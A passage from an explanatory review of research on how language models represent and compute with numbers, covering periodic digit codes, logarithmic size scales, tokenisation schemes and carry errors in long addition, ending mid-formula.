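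A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model stores each number as a single value, equal to the last digit plus B times the number of tens. If B is 0.01, then 3, 13 and 23 are stored as 3, 3.01 and 3.02, which are easy to tell from numbers ending in 4. If B is 1, then 13 is stored as 4, the same as the number 4. Numbers ending in 4 are still stored 1 higher on average than numbers ending in 3, so the wave of period 10 is as strong as before, even though nobody could recover the last digit from the stored value.

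Strong waves are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything useful about numbers. The helix result is better evidence, because when Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the vectors, the answers changed too. The LSTM's problem was also its design, since it learned usable patterns once Fu and colleagues added connections that let information skip a layer.

Fu and colleagues then retrained the Transformer on altered versions of the text. The waves appeared every time, but the scores for the last digit differed greatly:

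| Change to the training text | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4% |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77.2% |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45.0% |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers replaced with those from another text | 28.8% |
| Every number replaced at random, with the same overall frequencies | about 0% |

The model learns from the words around a number and from other numbers nearby. Swapping in numbers from another text kept those numbers in their original order but separated them from their words, and the score fell by almost two thirds. With only one number in each sequence, the model could learn from the words but could not compare numbers, and it got about halfway to the full score.

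The models learned much less about remainders that decimal notation doesn't show. Probes for the remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9 stayed near chance, so what the models learned from text had more to do with how people write numbers than with divisibility. What they did learn helped later, when the model trained on the original text learned to add six-digit and nine-digit numbers markedly faster than the one trained on random numbers.

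Models can also learn these patterns without ordinary text. Fu and colleagues found them in a Transformer trained only on nine-digit addition, with numbers split into groups of three digits. A Transformer trained on sums in which every number was a single token did not learn them reliably. Zhou and colleagues also used single-token numbers, which may be why their network needed pretraining.

### Is size on a linear or a logarithmic scale?

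Besides its circles, the helix has a straight line for a number's overall size. In GPT-J, this line is roughly even up to 99 and breaks sharply at 100. Researchers disagree about how models space numbers over wider ranges. On a linear scale, 10 and 20 are as far apart as 910 and 920, while on a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios are equal distances, they are as far apart as 500 and 1,000. Psychologists have long argued that people's intuitive sense of number is closer to logarithmic.

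*Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) compared linear probes, which can only take a weighted sum of a vector's components, with small neural networks, which can also fit curves. The networks did no better, which suggested that models represent a number's size along a straight line. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) instead used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. It found that the gaps between numbers' representations shrank as the numbers grew, and warned that linear probes may miss this.

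In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) argues that both findings are right. A smooth logarithmic curve is almost straight over any short stretch, so a linear probe can recover values from it even though the whole curve bends. To measure the overall shape, Cacioli put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into short sentences and measured the distances between their vectors. In the best layers of Llama 3 8B, these distances correlated at 0.93 to 0.96 with differences on a logarithmic scale and at 0.51 to 0.69 with ordinary differences. In Mistral 7B, the logarithmic scale also fitted better than the linear one in every layer tested.

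Cacioli links this to how often numbers occur. In about six million mentions of whole numbers on web pages, a number ten times larger than another was about a sixth as common. A system with limited room does best to keep common values further apart, which would produce a roughly logarithmic scale. The explanation is plausible, but Cacioli didn't test it by training models on text with a different mix of numbers.

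The proposal settles the dispute about overall size fairly well, but it gives little information about the circles. Apart from 15, every number above 9 in the test was a multiple of ten. All multiples of ten fall on the same point of the circle of period 10, so a code for the last digit would hardly show up in the results.

Models also keep track of size less accurately in real text than in artificial examples. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) used linear probes to read the logarithm of a number from Mistral 7B. The probe explained more than 99.8% of the variation in size on artificial examples, but only 51% on numbers in scientific papers. Half of its estimates for the papers were off by more than 19%. For the town of 12,345 people, a 19% error would give a population of about 10,000 or 14,700.

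It is also unclear how much models use this information. Cacioli shifted Llama 3's vectors along the direction of increasing size while the model compared quantities. In an early layer, this changed the model's answers about four times as much as random shifts did, though the change was still under three percentage points. In a later layer, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the shift had little more effect than random ones. The experiment tested only one direction in each layer, so it may have missed other ways that the later layers use size.

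### Are rare numbers harder for models?

If models learn about numbers from context, they should handle common numbers better than rare ones. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested this with GPT-J and two smaller models in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*. The models' training text is public, so the researchers could count how often each number occurs in it. They gave the models multiplication and addition problems, and compared accuracy on the most common 10% of numbers with accuracy on the least common 10%.

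With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 35.9% of multiplication problems right, but its accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher for the most common numbers than for the least common. On addition problems, it got 88.2% right and the gap was 16.8 points. The model was over 20 points better at multiplying by 24 than by 23. Even the least common numbers in these tests occurred millions of times in the training data.

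Razeghi and colleagues doubt that a model with such gaps is really reasoning. But common numbers also tend to be small or round, and multiplying by 10 is easier than multiplying by 87, regardless of how often you have seen either number. This probably explains part of the gap, but not the difference between 23 and 24, which are almost the same size, although 24 appears in multiplication tables and 23 mostly doesn't.

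Newer models can't be relying on remembered sums alone. Levy and Geva point out that Llama 3 8B can add seven two-digit numbers with about 50% accuracy. There are about 10¹⁴ such problems, far more than any training text could contain. The model could still have better vectors for common numbers, which would help it with sums it has never seen.

In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) looked for a frequency effect in text embedding models, which turn a sentence or passage into a single vector, mainly for use in search. They found no consistent advantage for common numbers. However, they estimated frequency from the length of each number's vector instead of counting numbers in training text, since earlier research had found that common tokens tend to have shorter vectors. The task was also very different from multiplication, so this is only weak evidence against the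 earlier result.

### When a changed digit barely registers

Because of place value, raising the first decimal digit of 0.4271 by one increases the number by 23.4%, while raising the fourth by one increases it by only 0.0234%. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MOMATUNE*, tested whether models' vectors reflect this difference. In 200 records of measurements from a particle physics experiment, they changed either the first or the fourth significant digit of a value and measured how far the record's average vector moved.

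The first change is 1,000 times as large as the second, but it moved the vector only 1.12 to 2.14 times as far in the seven models Lyu and colleagues tested. They call this "digit-blindness". The ratios were similar whether the tokeniser split numbers into single digits or groups of up to three, so the tokeniser doesn't seem to be the main cause.

"Blindness" is a little strong, because the vectors did move. The ratio need not be 1,000, but a model that stored these values mainly by size would have a very large ratio, even on a logarithmic scale, where the first change is still about 900 times the second. We would expect a ratio near 1 from a model that stores each digit separately, as in Levy and Geva's account. For long decimals in a list of measurements, the digits seem to matter much more than the size. Cacioli's numbers were short and mostly round, which may be why size stood out in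 that study.

After Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model further to predict the next token in such records, its ratio rose from 2.08 to 13.83. They used ordinary cross-entropy, so a model can evidently learn without a special loss that leading digits matter more, but it needs denser numerical data than ordinary text provides.

Text embedding models have particular trouble with numbers. Deng and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about finance, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For the question "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gave Alice a 20% stake and the other gave her 5%. A model got a question right if its vector for the question was closer to its vector for the correct answer than to its vector for the wrong one. The 13 models tested averaged 54%, where guessing would score 50%. They did best on short decimals such as 0.8, averaging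 62%, and did no better than guessing on four-digit numbers.

Part of the problem is that one vector has to represent everything in a sentence. When Deng and colleagues replaced the financial wording with plain questions such as "Which number is above 200?", most models improved. In another test, they wrote a sentence about a shareholder and varied only the size of the holding, from 1 to 1,000. Sentences with neighbouring numbers had almost identical vectors, while the vectors for the numbers on their own differed more.

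The models also did better when the answer had to be above some limit than when it had to be below one. A model that tended to pick larger numbers would show the same pattern, so the models may have answered some questions correctly without comparing the numbers.

Deng and colleagues also trained probes to read the numbers from the sentence vectors, and concluded that easily readable numbers don't guarantee good performance in search. Their scores don't support this conclusion, though it may well be true. The measure they used, adjusted R², should never exceed 1, yet all 13 models scored above 1, which happens when the vectors have more components than there are test examples. Such scores don't indicate how well a probe works.

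## How does cutting numbers into tokens cause errors?

Tokenisers cause two main problems with numbers. They may cut neighbouring numbers into different pieces, which hides the pattern that connects them. They may also cut the numbers in a sum so that digits with the same place value no longer line up. Models can learn to work around both problems with more training.

### How byte pair encoding treats numbers

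Most language models use a version of byte pair encoding (BPE), which began as a method for compressing files. BPE builds a vocabulary from a large sample of text. It starts with single characters, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens, and merges them into a new token. It then recounts and merges again until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. To cut up new text, the tokeniser applies the same merges in the same order.

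Suppose the only numbers in the sample are 710, which occurs ten times, and 711, which occurs twice. The pair 7 and 1 occurs twelve times, so BPE merges it into the token 71. The most common pair is now 71 and 0, with ten occurrences, so 710 becomes a token as well. If the vocabulary is then full, 711 stays in two pieces, 71 and 1.

Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, use these two numbers to illustrate the tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020). Nearly every multiple of 10 below 1,000 has its own token, but they found no clear pattern in which other three-digit numbers do.

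Longer numbers fare no better. A blog post, *Integer tokenization is now much less insane* (2024), shows how GPT-2's tokeniser cuts three consecutive numbers:

- 2249 → 2 | 249
- 2250 → 22 | 50
- 2251 → 225 | 1

The digits show that each number is one more than the last, but the model receives six different tokens, and nothing about 2 and 249 shows that they come just before 22 and 50. A later post on the same blog, *Right to Left Integer Tokenization* (2024), adds that common numbers such as 10000 and the years from 1930 to 2020 each had their own token. A model that reads numbers this way has to learn the same arithmetic separately for different splits, or memorise many of the results.

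### Single digits and groups of three

Many developers have since given their tokenisers a fixed rule for numbers. The table combines the lists in Singh and Strouse and in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026).

| Scheme | 2249 becomes | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain BPE | 2, 249 (in GPT-2) | GPT-3, GPT-J, Claude 2.1, the first OLMo |
| Single digits | 2, 2, 4, 9 | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Mistral, Qwen |
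| Groups of up to three | 224, 9 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, OpenAI's open models, Llama 3 |

Commercial models differ in the same way. *1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro splits numbers into single digits, while OpenAI's GPT-4o splits them into groups of up to three. The tokeniser of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 isn't public, so the researchers could only count its tokens.

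Grouping digits in threes saves money and time, because a nine-digit number takes three tokens to write instead of nine. *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems* (2024) found that models learn arithmetic from less data when each digit is its own token, but it suggests that developers may accept extra training to get a model that is cheaper to use. Grouping is also one suspected reason why models have ranked 9.11 above 9.9, since 9.11 ends in the token 11 and 9.9 ends in the token 9.

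### Grouping from the left and from the right

People group the digits of 1,234,567 in threes from the right, but tokenisers usually start from the left, which gives 123, 456 and 7. *IGC* (2025) notes that in Llama 3.1 the place value of a token therefore depends on the length of the whole number. In 12345 the token 123 stands for 123 hundreds, but in 1234567 it stands for 123 ten-thousands.

This matters most when a model has to add. Here is 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 under both groupings:

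| | From the left | From the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830, 208, 0 | 8, 302, 080 |
| Second number | 352, 945, 6 | 3, 529, 456 |
| Sum | 118, 315, 36 | 11, 831, 536 |

With groups from the right, the model can add each token to the one below it: 080 + 456 = 536, 302 + 529 = 831 and 8 + 3 = 11. Those three results are the tokens of the answer. (In other sums, a 1 may carry from one group to the next.)

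With groups from the left, the first pair gives 830 + 352 = 1182. The second pair gives 208 + 945 = 1153, which carries a 1, so the first sum becomes 1183 and the second becomes 153. The last pair gives 6. The full answer is 11831536, which splits from the left into the tokens 118, 315 and 36. The last digit of 1183 ends up in the second token and the last digit of 153 ends up in the third, so both tokens mix digits from two pairs.

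Singh and Strouse tested whether this affected OpenAI's 2023 models. They could send the models text but could not choose the tokens, so they used commas to force the grouping. Because no token combined digits with a comma, 8,302,080 had to split at the commas.

The main test had 90 addition problems using numbers with seven to nine digits, and each prompt included eight solved examples. Adding commas to the numbers raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

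The commas seem to have helped because of how they group the digits. Singh and Strouse tested two other explanations. One was that people often write large numbers with commas, but the results were about as good when spaces, full stops, dollar signs or hash signs replaced them, as in 8#302#080. The other was that longer text gives the model more steps of computation before it finishes its answer. But adding spaces around the plus and equals signs didn't bring the accuracy back, and neither did placing separators from the left, as in 830,208,0.

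### The fourth digit

A larger test of GPT-3.5 used 1,300 addition problems. In 400 of them, the answer was longer than both addends, as in the example above. When digits were grouped from the left, the model got only 8.25% of these 400 right. It always got the first three digits right, but the fourth digit was wrong in 365 of its 367 wrong answers. The other two answers were invalid or had the wrong length.

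The fourth digit is the first digit of the second token. In the worked sum, it is the 3 that had to move over from the first pair. The model's probabilities suggest that it got the token's last two digits right but picked the first at random. When its answer was wrong, the correct token was among its five most likely choices about half the time, as you would expect from a random pick among ten digits. Such a pick would be right 10% of the time, which is close to the model's 8.25%.

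The number of carries made no clear difference, so these weren't simply the harder sums. On the other 900 sums, where the answer was as long as at least one addend, GPT-3.5 made only 56 mistakes. Two thirds of those 900 had addends of different lengths, whose tokens don't line up with each other. Even if all 56 mistakes were among them, GPT-3.5 would still have got more than 90% of them right. It could evidently add numbers whose tokens didn't line up, but failed when the answer was split into tokens differently from both addends.

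Nearly all the remaining errors, under either grouping, were off by one in the last digit of a token, which is the digit that a carry from the next group would change. Singh and Strouse argue that such regular mistakes suggest a systematic but flawed procedure rather than a vague comparison with similar sums from the training text.

GPT-3.5 could also fix much of the problem itself. When it followed the solved examples and rewrote the sum with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the sum already had commas. It improved less when it only had to put commas in the answer.

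The gap was smaller in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5, and smaller still in GPT-4's June 2023 version. It widened in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume is a smaller model. They conclude that larger models are better at overcoming bad grouping. That is plausible, but OpenAI had not published these models' sizes, and their training may also have differed.

For open models, researchers can choose the tokens directly. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers, and the model did better with the digits grouped from the right than with its usual grouping. This supports the same conclusion without using separators such as commas. It also means a model can benefit from a grouping not normally used in its training.

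### How the written form affects learning

Those experiments used models that were already trained. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) examined how the way numbers are written affects what a model can learn. They took a pretrained T5 with 220 million adjustable values and fine-tuned it on just 1,000 additions, such as "What is 52 plus 148?". They varied how the numbers were written between runs and repeated the training with five sets of examples.

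| How 832 was written | Result on addition |
|---|---|
| 832 | barely learned two-digit sums; 0% from five digits |
| 8 3 2 | much better, but 0% at 15 digits |
| 8_3_2 | much better, but 0% at 15 digits |
| 0 8 3 2 (padded to a fixed length) | about 20% at 15 digits |
| eight hundred thirty-two | 40% to 60% from 5 to 15 digits |
| 8 100 3 10 2 | close to 100% up to 15 digits |
| 8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0 | close to 100% up to 15 digits |

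T5's ordinary tokeniser might cut 132 into 1 and 32 but 232 into 23 and 2. In the first form, the model therefore has to work out from only 1,000 examples which tokens stand for one digit and which for two. Spaces remove that difficulty, because every digit then has its own token. (The researchers who built GenBERT had already switched their model to single digits in 2020.)

Even with spaces, T5 still has to count the digits to the right of the 8 to interpret it as eight hundred. Counting gets harder as numbers get longer, and Nogueira and colleagues think this is why accuracy fell. The two most successful forms put each digit's place value next to it, so T5 doesn't have to count. Number words mark place value in a similar way, with "hundred" and "thousand", and T5's pretraining data probably included many of them. Words for numbers of 20 digits or more are much rarer, and the model failed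 on them.

The form of the numbers mattered much less with more data. Nogueira and colleagues also trained T5 on up to 10 million sums with numbers of up to 30 digits. With that much data, nearly every form reached more than 99.9% accuracy, and even ordinary numerals reached 97.9%. A model with an awkward tokeniser can therefore still learn addition, but a thousand examples can be nearly useless to it. This is a serious problem for large numbers in ordinary text, because each one appears rarely.

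### Does it matter more how models read numbers or how they write them?

The tokeniser determines both how a model reads numbers and what it has to write at each step, and a finished model uses the same tokeniser for both. Most explanations of these problems concern reading, but Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) argue in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* that writing matters more.

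Their argument follows from how the training loss works. For 347 + 231 = 578, a model that writes one digit at a time makes three predictions. Each is a choice among ten digits and has its own loss. If the model gets the 5 and the 7 right but not the 8, training corrects only the last prediction. A model that writes 578 as one token makes a single choice among 1,000. Its loss depends only on the probability it gives 578, so an answer of 579 is treated as entirely wrong even though two of its digits are correct. Random guessing would give the full answer one time in 1,000 either way, but the model that writes single digits gets much more specific feedback.

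To test this, Baeumel and colleagues trained small models of about 3.4 million adjustable values on sums of up to 999. The models read numbers either as single digits or as whole tokens and wrote answers in either form, giving four combinations. In the main experiment, the digits were reversed, so that 578 became 875. A model that writes digits can then start with the units, as people do on paper, and never has to predict a carry. The researchers trained 720 models in total, using 18 settings and ten random starting points for each combination.

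In the main training curves, models that wrote digits learned quickly and reliably, while models that wrote whole numbers did not always learn the task and ended up less accurate. Whether the models read digits or whole numbers made little difference to the curves.

Baeumel and colleagues then took the five best checkpoints (saved stages of training) of each combination and examined them with probes. These checkpoints had the following average accuracies:

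| | Writes single digits | Writes whole numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Reads single digits | 100% | 98.9% |
| Reads whole numbers | 98.6% | 85.3% |

Compared with the model that used whole numbers for both reading and writing, reading digits raised accuracy by 13.6 points and writing them raised it by 13.3, so these figures alone do not show that writing matters more. The best checkpoints also leave out the failed runs, which account for a large part of the difference in the curves. However, the curves use a learning rate (the size of each correction in training) of 0.0001, while all ten of the best checkpoints from the two mixed combinations came from a rate of 0.001. The contrast in the curves may therefore depend partly on the settings.

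A second experiment, with digits in the normal order, gives clearer support. For both kinds of model that wrote digits, the four best checkpoints all scored 100%. Among models that wrote whole numbers, the best checkpoints averaged 95.7% if they read digits and 89.9% if they read whole numbers.

### What the models work out in advance

The probes were used to predict each digit of the answer from the model's vector at the equals sign, before the model had written any of the answer. With reversed digits, the models that wrote one digit at a time had worked out only the units digit, which they needed first. Probe accuracy for the other two digits was close to 10%, the rate expected from guessing. In the models that wrote each number as a single token, all three digits were readable by the last layer, though the units digit was less clear in those that also read each number as a single token.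 The models apparently worked out little beyond what they needed for the next token.

In the normal order, a model needs to look ahead. The first digit of 347 + 231 is 5, but the first digit of 347 + 261 is 6 because the tens carry. As Baeumel and colleagues expected, the later digits became more readable in this order. The probe's accuracy on the second digit rose from 11% to 29% for models that read and wrote digits, and from 12% to 69% for models that read whole numbers and wrote digits. Both kinds of model wrote their answers the same way, so in this case how a model read the numbers made a big difference to what it worked out in advance.

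Larger models provide some indirect evidence. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), an earlier study by the same three researchers and two others, found separate pathways for the hundreds, tens and units in models with multi-digit tokens, which have to produce all three at once. It found only one pathway in models that write one digit at a time. But each model reads and writes with the same tokeniser, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reading multi-digit tokens from the effect of writing them.

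Singh and Strouse's results fit less well with the idea that only the written answer matters, because GPT-3.5 improved less from putting commas in its answer than from rewriting the whole problem. However, they changed the prompt of a trained model, while Baeumel and colleagues changed what models learned during training. How a model reads numbers could matter more in one case, and how it writes them in the other. Results from three-digit addition in very small models also can't show how large the effect is in a commercial model, especially one that writes out its working.

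If Baeumel and colleagues are right, comparing two models with different tokenisers partly means comparing two training tasks. They reviewed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from the main language-processing conferences of 2024 and 2025. Only 11 mentioned how the models split numbers, and 83 compared models with different schemes without saying so. Baeumel and colleagues don't claim that this changed the results in all 83. The difference may be negligible in many of them, but readers can't tell which.

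### Are single digits always better?

In controlled comparisons, models have generally done best when numbers are split into single digits. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* cites the experiments in *Number Cookbook* as consistently favouring single digits. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, where they trained models with 117 million parameters from scratch. They mainly studied encodings that give each number a single token, but they also compared single-digit tokens with tokens of up to three digits.

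When the models learned several tasks together, those that split numbers into single digits got 78.4% of multiplications exactly right, while those that split them into groups of digits got 29.0%. The gap was small for addition, at 96.2% against 92.6%. Groups did slightly better when a model trained only on calculating averages, scoring 0.976 against 0.965 on a rough measure of how many leading digits are correct. That lead is weak evidence against single digits, and a stronger practical objection is that they use more tokens, about 50 for a multiplication compared with 32 for groups.

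How much single digits helped also depended on the order of the training examples. By the same measure, single digits led by 0.893 to 0.450 in multiplication when training moved from easy problems to harder ones. Without that ordering, the scores were 0.484 and 0.339. For the models with single digits, the order of the examples mattered about as much as the tokeniser.

Comparisons between finished models are less clear. Reddy and colleagues tested four large models on 336 arithmetic problems, using different ways of writing the same numbers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only one known to split numbers into single digits, did consistently badly when the numbers contained separators, though Reddy and colleagues say that single digits cannot fully explain its low scores. But when Kreitner and colleagues tested models on plain additions with little or no reasoning, Gemini did better than the others in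 that group. It wrote about five times as many tokens as GPT-5, which may have helped. These mixed results are poor evidence for or against Gemini's tokeniser.

### Unfamiliar scripts and formats

The same study shows how much accuracy depends on familiarity with the digits. Reddy and colleagues rewrote the problems in 20 scripts that have their own symbols for 0 to 9, including Devanagari, Thai and Tamil, and left the arithmetic unchanged. Average accuracy fell by about 66% to 87%, depending on the model. Yet the models could usually read the symbols. When asked to convert them to ordinary digits, they got between 77% and 92% right on average.

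Tokenisers often cut rare symbols into several pieces, so a single digit may take more than one token. To separate this from other causes, Reddy and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results for 15 of the scripts and three of the four models, leaving out Gemini because its accuracy was too low. More tokens per digit went with more mistakes. By their estimate, one extra token per digit would lower an 80% chance of a right answer to about 77%. Switching to Perso-Arabic digits, the script with the smallest penalty, would lower the same 80% chance to about 52% even if the number of tokens didn't change, so the tokeniser explains only part of the drop. Giving the models a list that matched each symbol to its ordinary digit helped more than any other change to the prompt.

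Punctuation alone can cause a similar problem. Much of Europe writes 922.436,38 for the number that Americans write as 922,436.38. GPT-4o's tokeniser cuts both into the same groups of digits, 922, 436 and 38, with only the comma and full stop swapped. Yet when the models had to answer in the same format they were given, they did best with the American format and worst with the European one, out of six tested.

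Reddy and colleagues found that groups of digits separated by full stops often appear in training text as internet addresses, which aren't used in arithmetic. Including two solved examples in the prompt raised accuracy on formatted numbers by 20% to 60%, although the tokeniser still cut the numbers in the same way.

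## Why does arithmetic fail as numbers get longer?

On paper, people add from right to left, because a carry can change any digit to its left. A language model normally writes a number from left to right, so it has to choose the first digit before it has written any of the digits that produce the carries. Take 4,999 + 5,001:

| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Write | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
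| Units | 9 + 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Tens | 9 + 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 9 + 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Thousands | 4 + 5 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

In 4,999 + 5,001, the last carry becomes the first digit of the answer, 10,000. If the second number were 5,000, the units would add up to 9, nothing would carry, and the answer would be 9,999. So a model can't reliably get the first digit right unless it takes all eight digits of the two numbers into account.

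*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee et al., 2023) states that any procedure that writes a sum from the highest digit down needs every digit of both numbers from the start. Starting with the units requires only two digits and a carry at each step.

Most sums are easier than 4,999 + 5,001 because the next column to the right usually determines whether there is a carry. If its digits total 8 or less, there is no carry, and if they total 10 or more, there is one. Only a total of 9, which occurs for 10 of the 100 possible digit pairs, depends on the columns further right. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes that models rely on this pattern and look only one column ahead. With three numbers, the incoming carry can be 0, 1 or 2, so totals of 8, 9, 18 and 19 all depend on columns further right, and these make up 20% of cases. That would help explain why models have more trouble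 adding several numbers at once.

### Reversing the digits and writing out the steps

Lee and colleagues trained models with 10.6 million parameters from scratch to add numbers of up to three digits. With the answers written normally, accuracy levelled off at slightly over 85%, even with 10,000 examples. They then reversed the digits of each answer, so that 128 + 367 gave 594 instead of 495. Between 1,000 and 4,000 examples, the models went from unable to add to adding almost perfectly.

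Writing out the steps helps for a similar reason, because the model can read back each carry after writing it down. For 128 + 367, the steps are:

- 8 + 7 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1
- 2 + 6 + 1 = 9, so write 9 and carry 0
- 1 + 3 + 0 = 4, so write 4 and carry 0

The model reached 100% accuracy after 2,000 examples when the training data included a brief version of these steps, and after 1,000 when it included a more detailed version. Each of these examples is much longer than a plain sum, so the reduction in training data is smaller than the counts suggest.

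*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) tracked the errors of small models as they learned to add four numbers. Unlike children, the models mastered the highest digits first, whether they wrote the answer forwards or in reverse.

Reversed digits are also hard to introduce into a model already trained on ordinary text. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on reversed sums, the new format could interfere with what the models had already learned and lower their accuracy. Ni lists reversed digits among the methods that work well for models trained from scratch but often can't be applied to pretrained ones.

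### Lengths that a model has not seen

Someone who can add three-digit numbers on paper can also add thirty-digit numbers, since every column follows the same rule. The models that Lee and colleagues trained did well on the lengths in their training data but badly on longer numbers. They even struggled with a length missing from the middle of the training range. Researchers use the term "length generalisation" for the ability to handle new lengths.

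Arithmetic fails on longer numbers partly because the model has to match digits that are farther apart. Suppose every digit is one token. In 128 + 367, the 8 and the 7 are four tokens apart, and in a sum of two n-digit numbers, matching digits are n + 1 tokens apart. Training on numbers of up to 20 digits covers matching distances only up to 21, but 40-digit numbers require a distance of 41. If the model instead uses a separate vector for each position in the text, the vectors for the later positions have not been trained on sums.

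A model can also fail to apply what it learned about a digit in one column to another column. Lee and colleagues removed every sum with a 5 in the units column from the training data, but left 5s in the tens and hundreds. With reversed answers, the model's accuracy on sums that had a 5 in the units was 66%, compared with 99.9% for a model that had seen every digit in every column.

One remedy is to label the digits, so that 4999 becomes a4 b9 c9 d9 and 5001 becomes a5 b0 c0 d1. The model can then find the matching digit by its letter instead of its distance. *Position as Probability* (2025) lists several results of this kind. With labels and a method of encoding position called FIRE, a model trained on numbers of up to 40 digits got 99% of 100-digit sums right. With the same labels and other ways of encoding position, accuracy fell to 0%, so labels alone weren't enough. Another model, with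 a fixed pattern of attention, added 50-digit numbers perfectly after training on six-digit ones. (Abacus embeddings build similar labels into the vectors themselves.)

These results suggest that lining up the digits is a large part of the problem, because models could add very long numbers once they had help with it. Limiting the digits to 0 and 1 doesn't remove the difficulty. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) notes that ordinary Transformers without such labels also struggle to extend binary addition to longer numbers.

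### Many partial rules

Researchers have found little sign that general language models use the column method children learn. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how Llama 3 8B and three other models answer short problems such as 226 − 68. They looked at neurons, which are single values inside the small neural networks that follow attention in each layer. About 1.5% of the neurons in each layer, or roughly 200, were enough to get the answers right.

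Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even or when the answer has a certain remainder. No single neuron determines the answer, but several together can. If one raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another those from 120 to 165, and a third those ending in 8, only 158 is raised by all three.

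Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". To test the idea, they switched off all the neurons that implemented a particular rule. Accuracy on problems where the rule applied fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other problems. The model still got many answers right, evidently with the help of the remaining rules.

When Llama 3 8B got a problem wrong, the relevant neurons gave the correct number less total support than when it got one right. Slightly more of these neurons were active on the wrong answers, so the errors didn't come from too few rules applying. The difference in support was small and probably doesn't explain every failure.

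The rules are also more orderly than "bag" suggests. *Modular Arithmetic* found that neurons for even answers tend to belong to the group that produces the units digit, while those for answers from 900 to 999 belong to the hundreds group. In one example, while Llama 3 8B was working out 347 + 231 = 578, the researchers replaced the activity of its units group with that from 261 + 512 = 773, and the answer changed to 573. Such swaps changed only the intended digit in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

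Carries seem to depend on something other than the units group. When the researchers replaced that group's activity with its activity from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, the model leaned towards 572, which has the new units digit but the old tens digit. If the units group also controlled the carry, the answer would have been 582.

*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) found that by layer 17 of 32 in the same model, the vector at the last token of the problem held the whole answer. Switching off attention in all later layers left accuracy at 99.9% or more. Yan could edit a single digit of the answer by changing that vector in one direction, for example turning 423 into 453. But a direction that worked when the hundreds digit was 4 usually failed for other hundreds digits, unless Yan first rotated it to fit. The model therefore encodes the digits separately, but not fully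 independently.

All three studies used numbers that Llama 3 reads and writes as single tokens, so none shows directly how the model adds long numbers. A rule about answers between 150 and 180 can't handle a whole 20-digit sum. The model could reuse such rules for each group of digits, but it would then have to pass carries between groups.

### Near misses with carries

Larger models also make more mistakes as numbers get longer. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) gave models from 2025 and earlier 100 addition problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run short programs. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's wrong answers, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

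In a misalignment error, the model adds two numbers as though one had been shifted left or right. For 555555 + 123456, it might begin its answer with the digits of 5555550 + 123456. Most of the errors by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were of this kind. GPT-5, whose tokens group digits in threes, was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three.

Most of Claude's mistakes were what Bie and colleagues call close carry errors, in which the model carries when a column adds up to 9 or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. In 4,999 + 5,001, all four columns add up to 10, counting carries, so the model could make this error in any of them.

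About a fifth of columns in random sums are this close. If a model gets each of them wrong with probability p, its chance of getting through n of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 2%, a 20-digit sum has about four close carries and comes out right 92% of the time. A 75-digit sum has about 15 and comes out right 74% of the time. Accuracy would therefore fall with length even if no single step became harder. Bie and colleagues compared this formula with the models' behaviour on sums with exactly 15 close carries. It fitted Gemma 3 27B well and the others more loosely, partly because several models made fewer mistakes on the last close carry.

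Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer an explanation of why models go wrong at these points. They define a carry potential, which measures how much the columns to the right contribute to the current one. If r₁ is the total of the digits one column to the right, r₂ the total two columns to the right, and so on, then

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …

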